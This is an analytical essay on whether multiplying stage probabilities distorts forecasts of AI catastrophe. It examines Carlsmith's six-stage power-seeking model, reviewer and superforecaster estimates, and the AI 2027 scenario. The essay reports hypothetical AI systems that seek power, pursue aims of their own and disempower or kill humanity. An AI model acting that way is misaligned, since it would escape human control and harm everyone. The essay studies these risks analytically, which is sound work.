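This model includes surprises that could slow AI down but none that could speed it up, such as an international race to build AGI, an investment boom, or an expensive early AGI that makes the missing discoveries itself. Suppose each of these independently has a 5% chance of speeding up progress enough when it would otherwise fall short. The estimate then rises from 0.4% to more than 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to about 3%. Both percentages are invented, but when a product is this close to zero, almost any overlooked route can be more likely than the original chain.

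When a chain leaves out a route to the outcome, the product of its stage probabilities can still be a good estimate for that chain, but it is a poor estimate of the outcome's total probability. A forecaster can avoid this error by presenting the product as the risk of a catastrophe that happens in that particular way.

### Replies to the charge

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying conditional probabilities cannot itself be a mistake. Some defenders of the method call the belief that it is a mistake the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy." They accept that Yudkowsky is complaining about real errors, but say the errors come from assigning wrong probabilities or including stages the outcome doesn't require. If they are right, a critic who objects to a low product should say which stage's probability is too low or which route to the outcome is missing, because the number of stages alone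 is not enough to discredit an estimate.

Someone who skips the multiplication and guesses a 30% chance for an outcome that requires ten events is still implicitly assuming an average (geometric mean) probability of about 89% for each event, given the ones before. They may never have asked whether 89% is reasonable. Kaufman argues that writing out the steps forces people to think about them and helps counter the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go better than they do.

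Kaufman was defending his own estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would succeed. Yudkowsky had cited it as an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, he had counted the failure of his cryonics organization only in cases where society had not collapsed first. He had also thought it unlikely that simulating a person's brain would be too expensive, because a world that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers. He knew of another route, physical revival without a simulation, but gave it less than a 0.1% chance. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

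He conceded that an earlier version had so many categories for "other" problems that their combined probability reached 75%, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine surprising events as vividly as if one had watched them happen, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

Kaufman's best evidence that the method works comes from businesses, which often estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step. He says these estimates do much better than a guess at the overall rate. But a company can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, so its figures are already conditional on the earlier steps. AI forecasters have no such data, so they have to imagine that the earlier stages have happened, and the experiments found that people make errors when they do this.

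A more recent dispute applied the charge directly to AI catastrophe. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and listed five ways in which misaligned AI might fail to destroy or disempower humanity. He put the chance that people never build superintelligent agents at 10%. He then gave 70% to ordinary training producing safe aims, 70% to better methods succeeding if it does not, 60% to people shutting AI down after a near miss, and 20% to AI being unable to defeat humanity. All five must fail for the catastrophe to happen, so its probability is

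0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, accused the blogger of all three errors. The blogger had anticipated the objection, saying he had conditioned each figure on the failure of the others and that people can also go wrong by forgetting to multiply. He thought his case differed from Silver's because once Trump had passed the early stages, he would be very likely to pass the rest, whereas even a misaligned AI might well be stopped.

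His reply answers the simplest version of the charge, but it doesn't show that he conditioned enough on earlier failures. He gave better alignment methods the same 70% that he gave ordinary training, although the failure of ordinary training would suggest that alignment is harder than he had expected. The two figures are consistent only if he would have put the second above 70% without assuming that failure. If he lowered the second figure to 50%, and the chance of a successful shutdown to 40%, the product would rise from 2.6% to about 6.5%. Whether he should lower them depends on facts about AI.

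Harms has a stronger argument when he says the chain leaves out some routes to catastrophe. He mentions deliberate misuse, a single hostile system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human control. The blogger did consider misuse separately, and put the chance of it causing a catastrophe at about 8%, three times his 2.6% figure for the five-stage chain. A reader who took 2.6% as his estimate of all AI risk would therefore greatly underestimate the risk he sees.

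*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, is the fullest defense of the charge. It argues that multiplying stage probabilities gives systematically low answers, but that people usually give the wrong reason. According to the post, missing routes matter less than critics suppose, because an AI takeover would usually involve the listed stages anyway. This is plausible for a narrowly defined takeover but much less plausible for AI catastrophe in general, as the 8% for misuse shows.

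According to the post, forecasters go wrong mainly by underestimating how closely the stages are connected. One broad belief, such as that commercial incentives usually defeat caution, can influence the estimates for several stages. When forecasters imagine being wrong about one stage, they tend to revise that estimate but not the underlying belief. The post adds that people often make these estimates because someone disagrees with them. If the first three stages happen as an opponent predicted, the forecaster should start to trust the opponent about the fourth, even without understanding the opponent's reasons. Similarly, a trader who has lost money on three stocks in three days might sensibly hesitate before betting against the market on a fourth.

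This explains well why conditioning is difficult, but the evidence for a systematic bias is thinner. The post reports that reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave higher probabilities at one stage tended to give higher ones at others, and warns readers to put almost no trust in the calculation. The pattern shows that people differ in their general outlook, but it does not show that any of them conditioned too weakly. The post also includes a theorem that idealized reasoners, after enough correct predictions from a simple source, become almost certain of its next one. The theorem concerns the limit of a long sequence, so it has little bearing on a forecaster with five or six stages. The post notes a lack of good evidence that the method produces low answers in practice.

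### Which way the product errs

Each stage that an outcome requires is also a point where the outcome could fail to happen. Naming these possible failures separately can make failure as a whole seem more likely, so the unpacking effect is a further reason to expect a low product. When the chain leads to safety, a low product makes catastrophe look probable. Harms gives the example of someone who says that humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and who puts 99% on each year because it feels reasonable. The chance of surviving all hundred years is then 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe.

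It therefore matters which outcome the forecaster divides into stages. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model with four "layers" of safety: a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Humanity survives if any layer works, and each layer's chance of working is conditional on the previous ones having failed. Catastrophe again requires a chain of events, in this case the failure of all four layers, so overestimating each layer's chance of working would make the risk look too low. Underestimating those chances, perhaps by forgetting how people might respond once the first layers had failed, would make it look too high.

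Experiments on ordinary judgments have found a consistent gap between people's direct estimates of a joint probability and the product of their separate estimates. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* describes an early study in which Wyer asked people how likely someone was to have one attribute, another attribute, and both. Their direct estimates for both were systematically higher than the product of their separate estimates. Part of that gap could be reasonable, because multiplying is correct only if the attributes are independent, and people may have thought they tended to go together.

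In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, 39 people estimated the probabilities of two events and of both happening. On 56% of trials, the three estimates could not all have been right, whether or not the events were independent. These errors were more common when people estimated the combination first (62%) than when they had already considered the separate events (51%), so considering the events separately first seems to make estimates slightly more consistent.

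A direct guess will therefore often be higher than a product, but these studies do not compare either with what happened. Bar-Hillel's gambles provide a clearer test because the probabilities were known. People preferred a bet that required seven successful draws at 90% each to a bet on one draw at 50%. The product gave the correct probability, and people's intuition was too high. In an AI forecast, the stage probabilities are also guesses, so a gap between the product and the forecaster's overall estimate could come from an error in either one.

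## What do published stage-by-stage estimates of AI catastrophe show?

Some AI forecasters have published a probability for each stage of a chain and another for the whole outcome, so readers can check whether the probabilities are consistent. Most of them used the six stages that Carlsmith (2021) set out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while he was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still treats these stages as a leading version of the argument that AI systems will seek power and thereby disempower humanity.

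### Carlsmith's six stages

The chain ends in an existential catastrophe by 2070. By this Carlsmith means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilization could realistically have. He gave each stage a probability conditional on all the earlier ones:

1. Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people.
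2. Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failure (65%): some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
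5. Disempowerment (40%): the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): this loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The product is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

Carlsmith's optimism was mostly about the middle stages. He expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, and smaller accidents to prompt governments and companies to act. He also expected less careful developers to go ahead anyway and put pressure on others to follow.

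He presented the 5% as a rough estimate. When he tried low and high probabilities for the stages, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10% but gave no new probabilities for the stages.

In section 8 of the report, Carlsmith accepts that all three errors Yudkowsky attributes to people who multiply probabilities could affect his estimate. He treats his product as a lower bound, because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases.

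The same section gives two reasons his estimate might be too high. Visions of the future this specific usually turn out to be wrong, in his experience, and the people he talks to most about AI are heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his numbers but found it difficult.

As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three stages, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. If the number of stages had affected his answer, the three-stage version should have given a higher one. But he had deliberately made the two versions consistent, and he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six stages, so the agreement between the versions is weak evidence.

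### What the reviewers' numbers show

Twelve people reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities, which are in a public spreadsheet. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The table shows eight reviewers' answers, with the product of each reviewer's six stage probabilities next to the overall estimate that reviewer stated.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated overall |
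|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
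| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

Every product except Kokotajlo's is within about a percentage point of the stated figure. This doesn't show that multiplying introduces no bias, because many of the reviewers may have calculated their overall figure from their stages. Someone who put every stage too low and then multiplied would also show a perfect match. A useful test would compare the product with each person's direct estimate of the outcome, made before they saw the stages.

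Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the *AI 2027* scenario, clearly did more than multiply his stage estimates to reach 65%. In his review, he raised the multiple-stage fallacy and argued for giving at least some weight to pessimists' views. His 65% may include catastrophes that do not pass through all six stages. If it covers only the six-stage chain, his answers are incoherent, because with timelines at 77%, the other five stages would have to average about 97% to produce 65%, and his average about 89%.

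Reviewers disagree by far more than any general bias from multiplying could explain. Carlsmith's overall figure is more than 200,000 times Thorstad's, so a small correction to every stage would barely narrow the gap. Thorstad gave the higher probability for timelines, and most of the gap comes from alignment difficulty (0.1% against Carlsmith's 40%) and disempowerment (0.5% against 40%). He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that people would lose control permanently.

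### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy also funded a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organizes superforecasters, to have them review the report. The superforecasters first gave probabilities on their own. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and held a final round in May 2023. The results are the medians of their last forecasts.

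| Stage | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' estimates for the first three stages multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. But they were far more confident than he was that people would contain the problem afterwards. Their estimates for the remaining stages multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for his.

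Part of this gap has more to do with ethics than with forecasting, because whether a permanent loss of human power counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on how good a future the AI systems would create. If the superforecasters had given that stage 95%, as Carlsmith did, their product would have been about 0.5%. The definitions also led one superforecaster with AI expertise to give two sets of answers, depending on the meaning of "strategic awareness" (an AI system's understanding of what power would bring it).

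The superforecasters' overall figure of 1% is about five times the product of their median stage probabilities. Yudkowsky's argument implies a gap in this direction, but a group can produce one even if every member multiplies correctly. For example, imagine three people forecast a chain of two stages. One gives 80% and 20%, another gives 20% and 80%, and the third gives 20% to both. Their products are 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median product is 16%. The median for each stage is 20%, so the product of the medians is only 4%. If the third person had given 80% to both stages, the gap would have gone the other way, because the median product would still be 16% but the product of the medians would be 64%. The fivefold gap therefore can't show whether the superforecasters' stage probabilities were too low.

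Good Judgment's survey described the multiple-stage fallacy to the forecasters. Good Judgment then asked them whether the product of their stage probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given the same outcome directly, and in which direction. This is closer to the right test because it compares each person with themselves. But by then the forecasters had read that the method might produce low numbers and had worked through all the stages, so their answers could not show what they would have said at the start.

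The superforecasters also answered a simpler pair of questions. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their answer for the six-stage chain. But the shorter chain covers another 130 years, so both figures could be right.

### Does survival also need many things to go right?

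These forecasters all answered questions about the same chain of stages, so their answers cannot show how much the chain influenced them. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that it influenced them a great deal, because people trying to look reasonably uncertain give each stage something like 50%. Multiplying those probabilities gives about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. He was worried that Carlsmith's 5% lies comfortably between those numbers.

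The reviewers' answers only partly fit this theory. Carlsmith's stages average about 61%, which is suspiciously close to 50%. But Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same six stages and reached 30% and 44%, while Thorstad gave one stage 0.1%. People with strong views seemed to have no trouble expressing them in this format.

Soares also tested himself. He gave the three-stage version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then guessed that the six-stage version would give him a lower number, filled it in quickly, and got 69%. The gap is small, and it comes from one person who knew what he expected to find.

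Soares made more progress by objecting to a particular stage. He thought that few AI systems would be powerful enough to do $1 trillion of damage but too weak to disempower humanity, so a high-impact failure would usually lead to disempowerment. Carlsmith sympathized and said he had been thinking about revising the disempowerment stage to link the two more closely. Raising that stage's probability from 40% to 80% would double the product of his estimates to about 10%. Soares found this problem by arguing about AI rather than by counting stages, and it is the kind of weak conditioning that Yudkowsky warns about.

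Soares's broader objection concerns which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. Carlsmith had tried to correct for framing by restating his argument in positive terms, so that humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of the six premises is false. That gives about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the model is the same. Soares wanted a list of conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. He suggested, for example, that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. A cautious forecaster might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not endorse those numbers, but they show how a similar method can produce a risk of 77.5% instead of 5%.

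Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival really needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The effect of this is easy to calculate. Suppose that humanity certainly survives if all three conditions hold, and survives with probability q if they do not. Then

P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775q

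The chance of survival is 22.5% if q is zero and about 61% if q is 50%. It reaches Carlsmith's 95% only if q is about 94%. That is less optimistic than it sounds, because on his figures there is a 48% chance that by 2070 such systems are either not feasible or not strongly in demand, and many of those worlds would be safe without meeting Soares's conditions.

The survival chain can therefore be challenged in the same way as the catastrophe chain, because the outcome may not need every stage. Carlsmith thinks that some arguments really do require many things to happen, and that the skill is in choosing where to divide them. If one underlying fact would affect several stages, such as how competently the world responds to danger, he suggests making that fact its own stage. He also thinks three stages is close to the minimum, because powerful AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem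 and people have to fail to solve it. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, discusses an even shorter argument with only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will destroy humanity if they do. This avoids the problem of multiplying many cautious guesses, but nearly all of the disagreement is then about the second premise.

Eli Lifland, whose figures are in the table above, gave a more specific reason to think that Carlsmith's framing lowers estimates. Readers tend to picture a particular AI system and ask how likely it is to disempower humanity. Lasting safety requires that nobody, anywhere, deploys a system that does so. Suppose that 20 developers each have a 5% chance of releasing one. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

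1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Someone who pictures a single developer will find 64% absurdly high. Lifland suggested that forecasters should also work backward from stable, safe situations by asking how likely the world is to reach one. Carlsmith replied that a full account of good futures would involve many other subjects, including human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed but thought forecasters still needed to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

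The arithmetic supports him only if the developers' risks are fairly independent, and they may not be if everyone uses the same methods. A safe situation also wouldn't have to be permanent to prevent a catastrophe before 2070. A simple test of his psychological claim would be to give a random half of a group the catastrophe chain and the other half a survival chain, but none of these reviews includes such a test.

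### Does uncertainty about the stages lower the risk?

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest for essays on the future of AI, argues almost the opposite, that people overestimate the danger because they give each stage a single number and ignore their uncertainty about it. Its method comes from work by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why humans see no sign of alien civilizations.

In one survey, 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert, estimated the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI if someone builds AGI. They gave estimates for six stages adapted from Carlsmith's, and the average answers for the stages multiply to 18.7%. They also estimated the overall probability directly, and the average was 23.2%. For the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

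These gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but the products are only 20% to 25% below the direct estimates, a much smaller shortfall than critics usually have in mind. Averaging across people could also produce the gaps. Suppose one person gives each of two stages a 90% probability and another gives each 10%. Their products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%, but multiplying the average for each stage, 50%, gives only 25%. The same thing happens in any group where some members give higher probabilities than others at every stage, as some of Carlsmith's reviewers tended to do.

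To study uncertainty, the essay used a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each stage, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The essay's headline estimate of the risk is the geometric mean of the products, 1.6%.

The products cluster at the low end because later stages cannot offset a low answer at one stage. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth stage at 100% leaves that unchanged. So if people disagree widely about every stage, the product of a typical combination of their answers will be much lower than the average product.

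The probability of a catastrophe, however, is the mean of the possible combinations, not the typical one. If there is an even chance that the true risk is 0.1% or 30%, the geometric mean is 1.7%, but the chance of a catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 15%. Because the simulation drew each stage independently, its products should average out to the product of the stage averages, which is the original 18.7%. The essay acknowledges that the simple mean stays high and that 1.6% may not be the right figure for a bet. Its claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is compatible with a substantial overall risk if some other possible worlds are very dangerous. The claim also assumes that differences of opinion among 42 people reflect the range of possible risks, which they may not.

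The twelve overall estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers are a simple example of the same effect, with a median of about 3% and a mean of about 17%. If each reviewer is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability to use. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares account for about 85% of that mean, so the result depends more on how much weight those three get than on whether anyone multiplied correctly.

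### A ten-stage estimate of transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* estimates the chance of transformative AGI, not of catastrophe, but its longer chain of steps makes it a harder test of the stage-by-stage method. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an OpenAI engineer who has won several prizes in forecasting competitions, wrote it for a contest. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%, far above the paper's estimate of 0.4%.

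For the five technical stages, they estimated probabilities of 60% for algorithms, 40% for AI that learns faster than humans, 16% for computing costs below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work, 60% for robots, and 46% for chip and power production. They estimated a 70% to 95% chance of avoiding each of the five disruptions.

The 16% estimate lowers the result the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years. That would leave computers short by a factor of about 1,000, unless AGI needed much less computation than a brain.

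They knew that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they responded to two of Yudkowsky's criticisms. They said they had kept the stages general enough to cover different routes to AGI. They had also adjusted later estimates to assume that the earlier stages had succeeded. A world close to transformative AGI would build power plants and chip factories much faster than today's, so they raised the estimate for production. It would also face a greater risk of war and strict regulation, so they lowered the estimates for avoiding those.

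These adjustments show that they took conditioning seriously. Their answer to the objection that the model misses some routes is less convincing, because the model still leaves out surprises that could speed up progress. They told skeptical readers to try their own numbers and predicted that getting above 10% would be difficult. That requires an average of about 79% per stage, which is not extreme if success at some stages makes success at others more likely.

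Even if 0.4% is right, the risk of catastrophe could be higher, because the definition excludes AI that is superhuman but expensive, and AI that is cheap but good at only some kinds of work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that an AI system that designed a weapon capable of killing everyone would only have to do it once, so its hourly cost would be irrelevant. But they assumed that the contest's judges were more worried about dangers from AI doing ordinary work on a huge scale.

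### Whose early stages have held up?

By late 2026, much of what Carlsmith's timelines stage describes has arrived. The best AI systems outperform nearly all human experts in parts of mathematics and programming, and companies use them as agents that plan and carry out long tasks. It is harder to say how far these abilities extend to business or military strategy, or how well the systems understand what they could gain from power over people. But with more than 40 years left until 2070, the lowest estimates for this stage look much too low. One reviewer, Wallace, gave it 10%, Aschenbrenner 25% and Garfinkel 30%. Aschenbrenner has since changed his mind. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists a 2024 work of his among those that expect transformative AI, a higher bar than this stage, in 2027.

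Companies are also competing to build and sell more capable agents, as most reviewers expected for the incentives stage. So far, this fits Carlsmith's estimate of 80% and the superforecasters' 90% better than Thorstad's 20%.

However, being right about these stages does not favor high estimates of the overall risk, because almost all of the disagreement is about the later stages. The superforecasters gave 80% to timelines and 1% to the whole chain. One anonymous reviewer was more than 99% sure that the technology would arrive by 2070, yet put the overall risk below 0.001%. Setting both timelines and incentives to 100% and changing nothing else raises Carlsmith's product from 5% to about 10%, the superforecasters' from 0.2% to 0.3%, and Thorstad's from 0.00002% to about 0.00015%.

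The probabilities of the later stages might change too, though, because the speed of progress is evidence about them. Soares said humanity's odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070, since there would be more time to prepare. A forecaster who agrees should respond to early progress by raising those later probabilities too. Someone who expects developers to learn mainly from working with real systems has less reason to do so.

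Nobody can yet score the forecasts for those later stages. AI systems have not caused $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, but the forecasts run until 2070, so the absence of such damage so far is weak evidence about who is right. General forecasting skill doesn't show who is right either, because superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on the XPT's 38 short-run questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

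Recent developments cast more doubt on the estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Their forecast has not failed, because AI still falls short of doing nearly all valuable work, especially physical work. But their 16% probability for the stage on computing costs assumed slow progress in hardware and used the brain to estimate how much computation AGI would need. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the efficiency of AI algorithms has recently grown much faster than hardware, which makes the brain a less reliable guide. It also reports that in April 2026 the median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI on the prediction site Metaculus was 2032. If the first three of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten stages succeed, their figures for the other seven give a probability of about 10%, or 26 times their published estimate.

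## Do vivid scenarios and striking incidents distort the estimates?

Nobody has seen an AI system take power from humanity, so anyone who estimates the probability of the later stages of Carlsmith's chain has to imagine them. Availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, can still affect these estimates. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when people have no examples, they try to construct a way the event could happen, and the event seems more likely if this is easy. For example, someone might judge a politician's chance of losing an election by thinking of ways the politician could lose support. If people judge AI risk like this, a well-told story of a takeover could raise their estimates without adding evidence. They could also give too little weight to dangers they can't picture.

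### Remembered deaths and imagined elections

The classic evidence on vivid risks is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The researchers asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which of two causes of death, drawn from a list of 41, killed more people in the United States. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. On average (a geometric mean), the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. People could not avoid these biases even when the researchers described the biases and asked them to.

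Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate quiet ones. They suggested unrepresentative news coverage as one reason. Yudkowsky cited the study in his 2008 catalogue, along with a follow-up in which people's errors closely matched the amount of coverage in two newspapers.

The finding that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes has not held up well. The 1978 researchers never tested it statistically. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) did, and compared their data with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media gave dramatic causes more attention than their death tolls warranted, but people overestimated those causes only in the American data. Across the three studies, the results were about seven times more likely if drama made no difference to people's judgments than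 if it did. The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among those they knew did predict their judgments in every country.

So heavy coverage of a danger does not automatically make people overrate it. They may give less weight to cases they know only from the news, at least when they can compare them with cases from their own lives. People judging the risk of an AI takeover can't make that comparison, because none has happened. We don't know whether this makes the media influence them more. Pachur also limits his conclusion to judgments of how often people die from each cause, and allows that coverage may still affect how risky a technology feels.

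Imagining an event, as people have done in some experiments, is closer to what AI forecasters do. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. They had learned no more about the election than the others, so the difference came from imagining it. In later experiments, imagining winning a contest or being arrested also made people think it more likely to happen to them.

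Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) had students read about an invented disease. Some were given symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others were given symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined catching the disease with the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to get it. Those who tried to imagine the hard symptoms thought they were less likely to get it than students who had only read the description. They seem to have taken their difficulty in picturing the disease as evidence that they were unlikely to catch it.

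This matters for AI because some routes to catastrophe are much easier to picture than others. Films have shown robot uprisings for a century, but there is no obvious image for a gradual loss of human influence through thousands of business and government decisions. The same person could overestimate the chance of an uprising and underestimate the chance of a gradual loss of influence, so their total estimate could be too high or too low.

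Past experience can also limit what people imagine. Yudkowsky describes research on flood plains, where residents tended to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. Dams and levees made floods rarer, which encouraged people to take fewer precautions, and average yearly damage rose. He expected people to underestimate the risk of extinction for a similar reason, since humanity has no memory of anything like it. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the AI Incident Database lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes and biased hiring decisions. Readers could take these incidents as a warning of something worse, or they could conclude that society can survive AI accidents. If larger accidents are possible, the second conclusion repeats the flood-plain residents' mistake.

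Repetition could also push risk estimates up or down. Roy-Stang and Davies point out that people are more inclined to believe a claim they have heard many times, whether it is a doomsday headline or a company's assurance that its products are safe. They argue that this applies to AI but present no new data.

### *AI 2027* as a test case

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), is the scenario critics most often accuse of persuading by vividness. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. By early 2027 the company's AI systems are close to doing all its programming, and China steals one of them. The systems then speed up AI research so much that by the end of the year they far surpass people at every mental task. One of them, Agent-4, has developed aims of its own, and a whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of company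 and government officials must decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending they press on, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to safer methods and people stay in control.

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls AI 2027 a work of fiction that relies on narrative technique where it should rely on forecasting. He quotes its thriller-like passages about a troubled president and compares its appeal to the Linda problem, in which added detail makes a description seem more probable. He also complains that it discusses no serious alternatives and gives no probabilities for the individual steps.

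Marcus then supposes that the scenario needs eight independent breakthroughs or decisions and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. The product is about 4 in 100 billion, and he concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

That calculation is open to Yudkowsky's objections to multiplying stages. The steps in *AI 2027* are not independent, because an AI system very good at research would make the next technical advance more likely. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is about 0.04%, ten million times higher than the original result. This figure covers only this particular path. Marcus himself cannot rule out AGI within ten years, and he thinks the world is unprepared for it.

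A step in a scenario can also happen later than predicted. Marcus thought it unlikely that reliable agents would be advancing AI research by the end of 2025. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at leading companies. He would reply, correctly, that any delay moves the whole timeline back, but the catastrophe could still happen later.

The people who wrote the scenario agree that their exact story is improbable. In episode 50 of Filan's podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland described a trade-off between detail and likelihood. To tell the story, for example, they had to choose specific aims for the AI systems, and he recalled giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They accepted this because they found most claims about the future too vague to argue with. Critics can dispute a specific account, and people can check years later who was right. They also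 said that writing out the whole sequence, with the help of about 25 tabletop exercises, made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed.

Lifland told Filan that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, which was one reason to write one. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that the events were the team's best guess at what would happen, and that the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. If so, the prose cannot have created the forecast, though it could still affect readers.

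The authors might also have influenced themselves, since they spent more than a year imagining these events in detail. Carroll's result suggests that this would make the events seem more likely to them. The only available sign is evidence against such an effect on timing, because Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved later by the time they published. We can infer little from that shift about their estimates of takeover, and other evidence could have outweighed any effect of imagination.

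Lifland said the team tried to write an ending in which people slowed AI down for long enough to solve a difficult alignment problem, but could not make the politics realistic. He considered this a useful finding about how hard such a slowdown would be. He may be right, but the insight is hard to separate from bias, because the inference depends on how good the team was at thinking of paths. Judging an outcome unlikely because one cannot construct a convincing path to it is what Tversky and Kahneman meant by availability. A skeptic who dismisses the danger of an AI takeover because they cannot think of a convincing way for it to happen is reasoning in the same way.

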